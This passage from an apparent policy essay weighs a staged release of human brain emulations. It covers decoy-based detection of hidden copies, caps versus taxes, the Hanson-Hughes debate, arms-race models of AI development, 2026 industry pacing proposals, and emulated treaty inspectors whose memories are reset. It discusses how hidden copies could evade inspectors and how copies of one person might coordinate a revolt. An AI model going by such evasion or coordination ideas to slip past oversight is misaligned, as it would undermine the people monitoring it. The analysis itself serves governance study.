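Inspectors could also rehearse finding unregistered copies by searching for decoys that volunteer data centres had hidden on their own machines. The decoys would be programs with roughly the memory and network traffic of an emulation. If inspectors found all of 50 decoys, they could still be missing up to about 6 percent of similar programs, at 95 percent confidence. Real offenders would hide their copies more carefully than volunteers would. The decoys would also have to shrink as emulations came to need less hardware, since inspectors who can find a program running on 20,000 chips may not be able to find one running on 20. Bostrom and Shulman also expect wider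 use of cryptography to make some things easier to hide.

A regulator's ability to refuse permission is hard to judge from a statute. The best evidence would be a refusal that cost someone a lot of money and survived an appeal. Emulated animals could provide such a case years before any human emulation, if laboratories needed the same regulator's permission to run them.

Recognition abroad matters because copies can be in several countries at once. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a legal argument that if copies of a program entirely control companies in three jurisdictions, each company is a separate legal person, so a court that closes one or seizes another's assets does not affect the third. The software could also set up a new company abroad, for as little as an hour and seventy dollars, and then dissolve the old one. An emulation that had broken the rules at home could use the same methods.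 Governments can sign a treaty against this in advance, but they will not know whether a foreign court would give up a profitable copy until somebody asks it to.

### Why a condition differs from a date

A fixed date can arrive before the necessary work is done, as the European Union recently found with its AI Act. The Act was published in July 2024, and most of its rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard.

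In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU's rules on high-risk AI apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, depending on the type of system. According to the law firm CMS, the rules would apply no later than December 2027 for one type and August 2028 for the other, even without that confirmation. Legislators kept those two dates but dropped the condition, hoping that fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks that Brussels only gave itself more time.

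The final date in the Commission's plan guaranteed that a set of restrictions would eventually begin, but in a staged release a final date would guarantee that restrictions ended, even if inspectors had found no decoys.

Conditions have weaknesses too. Somebody has to decide whether they have been met, and people who dislike the decision will argue about what the words mean. "A reliable way to find unregistered copies" is almost useless as a legal test until the law specifies how many decoys inspectors must find, how small the decoys are and who hides them. Some conditions may never be met, which would turn a temporary limit into a ban that nobody voted for.

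In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He also proposes a programme of research on consciousness and suffering, whose results could end the ban early, extend it past 2050 or narrow it. A staged release could similarly combine set dates with evidence. The regulator would have to publish its finding on each condition, with reasons, perhaps once a year, and the cap would stay where it was until every finding was favourable.

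### How fast a stage may grow

Suppose that rules take R years to revise and that the number of emulations doubles every D years. Between one revision and the next, the population grows by a factor of

2^(R/D)

If revision takes two years, the result depends enormously on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | What 1,000 emulations would become |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4-fold | 4,000 |
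| Six months | 16-fold | 16,000 |
| Three months | 256-fold | 256,000 |
| One month | About 17 million-fold | About 17 billion |

Two years is a reasonable guess for how long new rules would take. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication, although the amendment that moved its dates took only about seven months. Even in seven months, a population that doubled monthly would grow 128-fold.

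Running 17 billion emulations would take an immense amount of new hardware, so growth that fast would stop when spare chips ran out. If an emulation needed only 20 chips, the stock projected for the end of 2027 could run 5 million. A thousand emulations that doubled monthly would reach that number in a little over a year, when legislators who had begun revising the rules for a workforce of 1,000 would be only about halfway through.

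The same formula gives a maximum growth rate. If a country could tolerate tenfold growth between revisions to the rules, and revisions took two years, the population could safely double about every seven months. That is about 10 percent a month, the limit in the last row of the schedule. A regulator that could revise the rules in six months could allow 47 percent a month. But that rate would multiply the population roughly 10,000-fold over two years, so it is safe only if officials can also understand within six months what the last increase did to wages, elections and crime.

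### The Hanson and Hughes debate

A speed limit does little if employers can ignore it. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) covers this problem, among other topics. In his book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected on a transhumanist mailing list in March 2006, and the journal Hughes edited published the exchange the following year.

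Much of the exchange between Hanson and Hughes concerns whether Hanson had recommended the future he described. Hanson said that he had mainly forecast it. He explained that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest, and then ask what various policies would change. Hughes remained sceptical because Hanson had argued in the essay that nearly everyone could gain from the change and had given little space to democratic alternatives.

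They also disagreed about redistribution. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor, whether human or emulated, through a guaranteed basic income. Hanson asked who the poor would be. People could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied many times or few, which makes eight classes. A family of a million copies living at subsistence might contain the poorest individuals in the country and still be one of its richest families. Hughes admitted this was a serious problem and wondered whether a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. He found the prospect troubling and saw it as another reason to "phase them in cautiously".

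Hanson maintained that a government could keep emulations' wages far above the cost of creating them only by preventing the great majority of emulations from existing, which would take population controls far more severe than China's. He thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he saw the missing emulations as a real drawback of such a policy, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, and that limits on copying would make perfect sense. He also wanted laws to change which workers prospered. These would limit everyone's work to 50 hours a week, ban employers from using drugs or implants to make workers loyal, and reserve at least 30 percent of each emulation's processing time for its own use. If the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, as he understood Hanson to expect, he would want strong regulation to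 slow it down.

Hanson argued that the further a law moves wages from their unregulated level, the more people gain by evading it and the harsher the monitoring needed to enforce it. He found it hard to imagine regulation raising emulations' wages more than tenfold, from perhaps $1 a year to $10.

Hughes answered that imperfect enforcement is no reason to abandon law. Employers already dodge minimum wages, many people evade taxes, and slavery survives in many countries, but he thought the remedy was a more capable state. He said he broke the speed limit every day on his drive to work and had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeder would take perhaps ten times as many traffic police, which nobody could afford. If cheap sensors could catch them, voters could choose between enforcing the limit and raising it. Hughes hoped for similar tools against illegal copying, though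 he granted that democracies sometimes spend unwisely on security and damage liberties.

Hanson replied with an example. An emulation called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. The hardware for each costs $1 a year, but the law has raised the wage to $100. If Smith obeys the law, he pays

10,000 × $100 = $1,000,000 a year

If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays

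10,000 × $1 = $10,000 a year

plus whatever it costs to hide the computers. His copies presumably won't complain. To stop him, Hanson said, a government might have to inspect every computer able to run emulations at a competitive cost, or else estimate accurately how many workers every product requires. It would also have to prevent "free wage zones" anywhere in the world, so global governance would be necessary. "Here we agree," Hughes wrote, and the debate ended there, apart from closing remarks.

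The rest of the example, which Hughes never answered, weakens his comparisons. An underpaid human worker can report her employer and a speeding driver passes witnesses, but Smith's copies want his business to succeed as much as he does. Smith saves $990,000 a year, so if inspectors had a 10 percent chance of catching him in any year, the fine would have to exceed $9.9 million to deter him on financial grounds alone, and he might not have that much.

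But the example depends heavily on the price of $1. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity to run a one-watt device for a little over a year. Smith's 10,000 copies would draw no more than about 11 kilowatts, the power of a few electric kettles, so he could hide them in a cellar. If each copy needed 20 H100 chips, at up to 700 watts a chip, the same workforce would draw up to 140 megawatts. That is more than 100,000 American homes use on average, and inspectors could detect it from the electricity bill.

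Hughes's confidence in ordinary enforcement is therefore reasonable for the early stages of a release, when hidden copies would need a data centre. Hanson's pessimism fits general release much better, when rules that hold the legal cost of a worker at a hundred times the actual cost are likely to fail. If the legal cost were ten times the actual cost, Smith would save only $90,000 by cheating, an eleventh of what he would save at a hundred times.

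### Taxing copies or forbidding them

In a 1994 essay, Hanson recommended that, if voters insisted on action, politicians should tax emulations and copies instead of forbidding them, and pay the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without emulations.

In the earlier example, the most willing contract lawyer kept copying herself until the wage fell to c + m, her running cost plus what she wanted on top, which came to $12,000. With a yearly tax t on each copy, she would stop when the wage reached

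w = c + m + t

A tax of $58,000 would keep the wage at $70,000. The right cap on the number of copies would do the same, but permit holders would get the $58,000 unless the government auctioned the permits.

If officials misjudge how many copies employers want, a tax produces an unexpected number of emulations, while a cap produces an unexpected wage. Early in a release, too many emulations would be the worse mistake, because wages can recover but a copy, once made, has a claim to go on existing. That favours starting with a cap. A tax makes more sense at general release, once officials have seen how employers respond.

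A tax would not prevent evasion, because if the government charged Smith $99 a year for each copy, he would save the same amount by hiding them as he did by evading the minimum wage. Hanson also noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, since most copies would earn far less than the humans who received the money. He thought especially heavy taxes on emulations were unwise because they might give emulations a reason to revolt.

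David Brin, a novelist who commented on the debate, suggested that by making rapid copying expensive, the tax might also help emulations that put a lot of care into a few offspring compete with those that simply multiplied.

### Integration or segregation

Hanson's warning about heavy taxes was part of a broader argument for integration. He wrote that short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, but they don't, because some of their best friends are tall and they can't be sure that blond people wouldn't be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He advised against treating them as property, or banishing them to space, the seas or "the attic" to spare other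 people's feelings.

A staged release partly conflicts with this advice, because the research stage deliberately keeps emulations apart. Confining them to a few trades, with fewer rights than their human colleagues, could also create the separate economic class that Hanson feared. The schedule above therefore lets the first 1,000 work in any trade. People would be less likely to regard them as a foreign population if they worked among human colleagues and used the same banks and courts. But spreading them out would make them harder to study, since a few dozen emulations in each trade would have no visible effect on wages.

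Hanson's comparison with short people is weaker for copies of one person than for emulations in general. Short people are mostly strangers to one another, which makes a secret uprising difficult to organise. A million copies of one woman begin with the same memories and much the same aims, so they could find it far easier to act together. Friendly treatment might give them less reason to do so, and limiting the share of the workforce descended from any one person would make it harder.

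Giulio Prisco, another commentator on the debate, doubted that society would divide into humans and emulations. He expected people to use biological and artificial bodies as needed, make copies of themselves and merge with others. If he is right, a schedule based on the number of emulated workers would eventually become unworkable, because it would be unclear who counts as one. But he also expected the first emulations to appear in a society much like today's, where the distinction would still apply.

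### Whether the limits would end on time

The closest precedent for admitting workers in stages worked fairly well. When eight central and eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004, existing members could keep restrictions on workers from those countries for two years, then for three more, then for a final two. According to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, a country could use the last two years only if its labour market suffered or risked serious disturbance. A country that had already opened by then could close again under a safeguard clause. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened at once. Germany and Austria kept their restrictions for the full seven years, and AK EUROPA, which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, reported that Austria got its extension although the European Commission had spoken against it. The transitional period still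 ended on schedule on 1 May 2011, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency.

Governments kept the limits for as long as they could. The limits ended because all the members had agreed on an end date, and because the burden of proof had by then shifted to countries that wanted to keep them. Setting an end date was also fairly safe, because the eight countries had a known number of workers and that number could not double in a month.

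By contrast, a temporary limit on commercial whaling is still in force. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catches at zero from the 1986 season, and planned to review the effects and consider new limits by 1990. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling, a defining moment, turns 40* (2026) quotes a campaigner who credits the ban with saving the great whales from extinction, so a temporary limit that becomes permanent is not always a failure. It probably helped that commercial whaling was already in decline and that some fleets had stopped before the ban began. Even so, Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Iceland did so in 2006 under a reservation, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

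Limits on emulated workers would put much more money at stake for both supporters and opponents. If a permit to employ an emulated contract lawyer saved its holder $58,000 a year, 100,000 similar permits would be worth $5.8 billion a year, and their holders would lose most of that if the cap disappeared. Human workers in the same trades would also want to keep the cap, and so might emulations who already had jobs. Employers, lenders and owners of idle chips would want it gone, along with people who hoped to be scanned before they died. As running costs fell, these opponents would have more to gain from removing it. A cap on numbers therefore seems more likely to collapse early than to last forever, particularly if other countries have already dropped theirs.

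Restrictions on what emulations may do, such as rules against owning property or leaving an employer, could easily outlast the emergency that justified them. They burden human voters very little and make money for employers, while the emulations they harm may have no vote. *Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* notes that governments have made few choices about the treatment of digital minds, but that such choices may soon become entrenched. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

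This suggests that the two kinds of limit should end differently. The cap on numbers should rise only when the conditions hold, because a mistake would be hard to undo. Restrictions on owning property, changing jobs or refusing work should lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew them, so that the burden falls on those who want to keep them, as it did in Europe. Voting rights fit neither arrangement well, because their effect depends on how many copies exist. A legislature that promised them by a certain year would have to keep the cap in place until it had decided how to count copies.

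## Whether a delay could hold against rival firms and states

A government can enforce a cap on emulated workers only on its own territory. Shulman argued in 2010 that this would undermine national rules, because a country that restrained copying would lose ground to one that did not. Hanson had written in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would develop emulations anyway, so a ban elsewhere would only postpone the transition.

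### The argument from competing states

Shulman's argument has four steps, and each needs a premise that someone could deny.

1. Copying rules cost a country growth. This assumes that the rules forbid something very productive. Shulman has in mind copies who accept deletion, so that an employer can start a rested copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold.
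2. Growth becomes military power. If economies doubled every few weeks, as Shulman thinks possible, the fastest-growing country could soon own most of the world's output and weapons. This assumes that it could build the weapons before its rivals reacted.
3. Other countries drop their rules or fall behind. This assumes that they can't stop the leader by force or embargo, and can't grow nearly as fast under rules of their own.
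4. Only a singleton could prevent this. This assumes that ordinary treaties would fail.

Governments already think about AI in much this way. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world, and presents deregulation as part of the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

Shulman also gives a military reason to fear the less regulated country. Suppose either of two powers could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. That prospect would deter people who care about their own survival, but it might not deter copies who regard deletion as routine, since they could soon replace their losses on new hardware.

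If one country gained a large enough lead to disarm all the others, it would also become a singleton, and it would be the country that had regulated least. With no rivals left, it could adopt copying rules, but by then its population would consist largely of the copies that the rules were meant to prevent.

### How quickly one state could overtake the rest

Let s be a state's share of world output, D the time its output takes to double and G the doubling time everywhere else. The state produces as much as the rest of the world combined after

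t = log₂((1 − s)/s) ÷ (1/D − 1/G)

The rest of the world produces 99 times as much as a state with 1 percent of world output, so the state must double its output about 6.6 more times than the rest to catch up. If it adopts emulated labour and doubles its output every year, while the rest double theirs every 15 years, it catches up in 7.1 years. If it doubles its output every month, it catches up in less than seven months.

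| Share of world output at the start | Doubling every five years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 75 years | 10.7 years | 10 months |
| 1 percent | 50 years | 7.1 years | 6.7 months |
| 25 percent | 12 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 months |

A state's initial size makes little difference. If its economy doubled every year, a country with a thousandth of world output would take about ten years to reach the current world total, compared with about seven for a country ten times larger. A treaty among the great powers would therefore have to cover small countries too, or at least those with good access to computers.

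The growth rates are much less certain than the arithmetic. The 15-year doubling time comes from Hanson, who contrasts it in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* with about 900 years before industry. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he says that farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, and guesses that a similar jump would soon have the world economy doubling in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Two past jumps are also weak evidence for the size of a third.

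The table also assumes that the rest of the world uses no emulated labour. Suppose instead that every country uses it, and only the small state rejects copying rules. Its output doubles every 12 months, while the rules lengthen the doubling time elsewhere to 13 months. The small state would then need 86 years to catch up. If its output doubled every month and the rules had the same proportional effect elsewhere, it would need about seven years.

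So the first premise matters most, and Shulman's argument supports it only for some rules. A country that banned emulated labour, or capped it at a few thousand workers, would forgo nearly all of the new growth. A register of copies, or a limit on how many workers descend from one person, might reduce growth very little. Competition therefore threatens a long delay and the early stages of a release more than it threatens moderate rules that a country intends to keep.

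### What could slow the overtaking

If the small state had one percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, about 400,000, it could run only 20 emulations, or 20,000 if engineers compressed each one a thousandfold. Even 20,000 would be a tiny workforce for an economy worth more than a trillion dollars. Seven doublings would take the state's stock of chips to 51 million, more than the 40 million or so projected for the whole world at the end of 2026. Better software and faster chips would reduce the number it needed, but the state would still depend on a few enormous chip plants, most likely in other countries.

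It would also need electricity. At 700 watts each, 51 million chips would draw about 36 gigawatts before cooling, roughly 1 percent of the electricity the world now generates. That is the entire present supply of a country with 1 percent of world output, if its share of electricity matches its share of output. Doubling this supply in a year would take an extraordinary building programme, and doubling it in a month would be impossible while people do the building. The right-hand column of the table therefore applies only once robots can build and run factories.

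Money would also limit the small state. Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that explosive growth requires a technology that greatly raises the return on investment, and that the world's total wealth then limits how much people can invest. Most of that wealth would belong to people in the regulated countries. Their governments could forbid them to invest in the small state, which would slow it down, or let them buy shares, so that they would own part of it if it overtook their own countries.

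Trade works similarly. A country that produced little besides legal advice and software would soon saturate its home market and have to sell abroad, where governments could tax or refuse its exports. To escape that dependence, it would need its own mines, farms and factories.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025), published by the research group Forethought, considers how trade, the spread of technology and access to space resources might affect a leading AI country, and describes scenarios in which that country ends up with more than 99 percent of world output. It deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene by force. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. A government that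 expected to lose its independence would have a strong motive to impose a blockade, and seven years would leave plenty of time for one, though seven months might not be enough for a coalition to agree on anything.

### What a race model implies

Competition can also weaken precautions before anyone has an emulation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, and they suggest the model also suits other technologies that give the first developer a large advantage.

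In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability affects who wins and the less a team gains by taking risks.

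For emulation, s could stand for how much of a set of copying rules the winner puts in place before it starts copying on a large scale. Each team relaxes its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the added danger. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, every team settles on

s = μ/(e · n)

or on complete precaution if that comes to more than 1. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ = 2.

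| What teams know about capability | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity between them usually make the race more dangerous. However, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Teams are safest when they know no team's capability, not even their own, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

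In 2026, few people work on brain emulation, and nobody knows how much biological detail it needs or who is closest. An emulated mouse could persuade legislators to start writing rules, but it would also show every laboratory and defence ministry roughly how much work remained. A race to develop the technology might well begin at the same time as the effort to regulate it.

However, teams in this model cannot make agreements or watch one another for cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, probably because a firm will hold back only if it can tell that its rival is doing the same. Not knowing each other's capabilities may help rivals who have no agreement, but it makes an existing agreement harder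 to keep.

The assumption that a disaster ruins everyone is also doubtful for emulation. Suppose a country allows unlimited copying, wages collapse and copies of one woman decide its elections. The investors who financed her might consider this a success, in which case they would have less reason for caution than any team in the model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a sense of how much fear it takes to hold rivals back. In a simplified version of its game, two players each always act safely or always act unsafely. Two safe players get 59 each. A player who is unsafe against a safe one gets 121.6 if no disaster follows, while the safe one gets 5.4. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the chance of disaster exceeds

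1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 51 percent

When the risk of disaster is below 51 percent, a player does better by defecting. Between 51 and 92 percent, mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. These thresholds depend on the payoffs used in the experiment. But few writers on emulation think that unregulated copying would have an even chance of ruining the country that allowed it, and if the risk is lower, fear alone probably won't stop rivals from defecting.

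*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two countries that can either race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium, and finds that self-interest could favour the moratorium. A country that loses the race safely gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, a country has little reason to take risks to win. In effect, Shulman argues that W would be very large for emulation. The more slowly the winner would overtake its rival, the more the result applies.

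### Restraints that scientists and governments have tried

Biologists have held back from profitable or prestigious work several times, with mixed results.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. No one is known to have broken the pause, which lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety guidelines in February 1975. But it covered only a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, in a field small enough for the leading people to know one another, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Genentech, the first company founded on the technique, dates from 1976. In 1977 a San Francisco group racing rivals to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The group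 destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved molecule, losing only some time. The breach was small, but it came about as soon as researchers had a valuable result to compete for.

The restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Dozens of countries banned it after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. No confirmed case has followed, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by much the same method used for Dolly, in work published in 2018.

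Revulsion probably explains part of this, and Hanson expected it to affect emulation too. He wrote in 1994 that if voters get upset about genetic modification or foreign workers, they could react far more strongly to wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values, and might ban them. But cloning a person also pays very badly. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a cloned child would take as long to raise and educate as any other. A defector would gain notoriety and perhaps a fee from a few wealthy clients.

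With heritable genome editing, one person did defect. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. The benefit to the children was slight, since doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching a child, and He Jiankui had mostly hoped for fame. China could punish him because its government had no stake in his success. The potential reward for such editing may be growing. The American company Preventive said in 2025 that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether it can be made safe. This research breaks no agreement, but it would have been hard to finance in 2019.

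A firm or state that broke a delay on emulation would earn far more. The first firm to employ a thousand copies could save up to $140 million a year before wages fell, based on the earlier figures for contract lawyers. A state could hope for the growth shown in the table above. Revulsion might keep most democracies from allowing this for some years, but for the delay to hold, it would have to stop every country with enough chips, including those whose governments care little about what voters find repugnant.

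### Pacing frontier AI in 2026

The current attempt to slow AI development is a closer parallel, because the payoff is large and the rivals are firms as well as states. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. It gives the same reason as Shulman, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

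On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower gains in AI capability. He wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026). On 29 September six firms signed an accord at the White House, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

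On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may get ahead of people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British proposal for a global pact on human control.

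Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is the third step of Shulman's argument, and Amodei accepts it even though he wants restraint. He would pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls, and he welcomes a US-China hotline for reporting incidents.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large firms can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had argued in September that the laboratories were free to slow down on their own and should face product liability instead of an approval system. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate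 AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* helps to show where Sacks's alternative falls short. It divides the pressure to race into impatience, danger to other people, and competition with rivals. Liability can make a firm pay for harm to others, but it does not address the fear that a competitor will finish first. Only a rule binding all the competitors would remove that fear.

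VandeHei and Allen write that by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A strict reading of the race argument would not predict this, since Anthropic slowed down without a guarantee that others would. But the delay was very short, and even a 90-day wait, the longest in the proposal, would end before an emulation regulator had hired its staff.

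Supporters of copying rules can take some encouragement from how quickly fierce competitors agreed in public, and they would start with a smaller field that has no revenue to protect. But agreeing in principle was the easy part, and the companies have not yet had to obey a limit that made one of them lose its lead.

### Control of chips, and leaders with time to spare

A coalition might not need every country's consent if it controlled something they all needed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement on AI in which the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

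Advanced chips are the obvious input to control for emulation. Suppose a coalition holds 90 percent of the 100 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2027 and sells none to outsiders. The outsiders would have 10 million. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, they could run 500, which would hardly alter the balance of power. If each needs only 20, they could run 500,000, and those emulations could help design and build more chips. The embargo therefore becomes less effective as emulations need less hardware. It also gives outsiders a reason to build their own chip plants, which takes years but only has to be done once.

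A country or project that is well ahead could simply wait. In the version of the race model where everyone's capability is known, the leader's level of precaution is

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the second team. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can afford complete precaution. Export controls affect both quantities. If they double a country's lead but also double its rival's hostility, and the hostility is mutual, precautions stay where they were.

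A leader also has to know that it is ahead, protect its files from theft and want rules on copying. Amodei thinks a leading company can influence others by example, because recruits choose it for its safety practices and competitors copy those practices to attract staff. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An emulation project with a three-year lead would have the same problem, because its first success would show rivals that emulation is possible.

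### Emulations as treaty inspectors

Shulman suggests that emulations might solve the problem he describes by enforcing agreements that people cannot. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. The states form joint inspection teams that include copies of both people, and each state lets the teams into its territory.

The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. All members see the same sensory feeds, and each has an independent way to alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages are public and kept short to leave no room for codes. Officials regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state to make them forget any secrets they have seen that are unrelated to the treaty. A state could then admit inspectors without fearing that they would help its enemy plan an attack. Shulman suggests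 that governments could extend the method to more and more lineages until the coalition amounted to a singleton.

The plan addresses governments' frequent refusal of inspections because inspectors learn too much. But each side would have to trust the computers that run the teams, which one side would presumably have built. Inspectors can also examine only the machines they know about. And the plan assumes that states are already staffed by copies who accept deletion, which is much of what copying rules are supposed to prevent.

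In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values can support coordination on such a scale. He argues that successful species and organisations share values closely in small units, such as a single brain or a team, but much less in large ones, such as a nation, and that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. He thinks Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

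Hanson's objection is stronger against the singleton than against the inspectors. Each member of a joint inspection team watches the others on behalf of its own side, so the team does not need common values. It needs copies of one person to stay loyal for a short time before someone resets them, and Hanson accepts that loyalty works fairly well in small groups. A world government made of many lineages would need much more than that, and would need it permanently.

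Joint inspection teams staffed with emulations could not help enforce a delay of the first emulation, because there would be no emulations to staff them. Governments that agreed to the delay would have to monitor each other using human inspectors, chip records and electricity bills. Joint teams could help at the later stages of a release, when emulations need so little hardware that human inspectors can no longer find them.

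## How the case changes if AI arrives first

The case for copying rules has so far assumed that emulations would be the cheapest source of skilled digital labour. Hanson assumed this in 1994, when he supposed that engineers would learn to copy minds before they could build them. If human-level AI comes first, employers may have little reason to copy anyone. AI could also finish the neuroscience needed for emulation, perhaps faster than a legislature can act. People who hoped that emulations would make AI safer would lose some or all of that benefit.

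### Which is likely to come first

For a long time, it was unclear whether emulation or AI would arrive first. People expected emulation to take many decades, but their guesses about AI varied widely. By the time Foresight Institute held its workshop in May 2023, many researchers expected AI much sooner, and some were asking whether a crash programme could speed up emulation too. Robert McIntyre discussed uploading a human within five years. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan that allowed ten years before powerful AI. It combined swollen-tissue microscopy with experiments on lab-grown brain tissue, and used AI to fill in what can't be observed in a dead brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a later dialogue about the plan. Its organiser thought the idea was "huge if true" but found that few people had heard of it.

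Later forecasts for emulation are more cautious. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, wrote for Asimov Press in 2026 that a convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and they depend on researchers first succeeding with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. He thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later. He also expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so the first human model would not be a copy of any one person, and an emulation of a particular contract lawyer would come later still.

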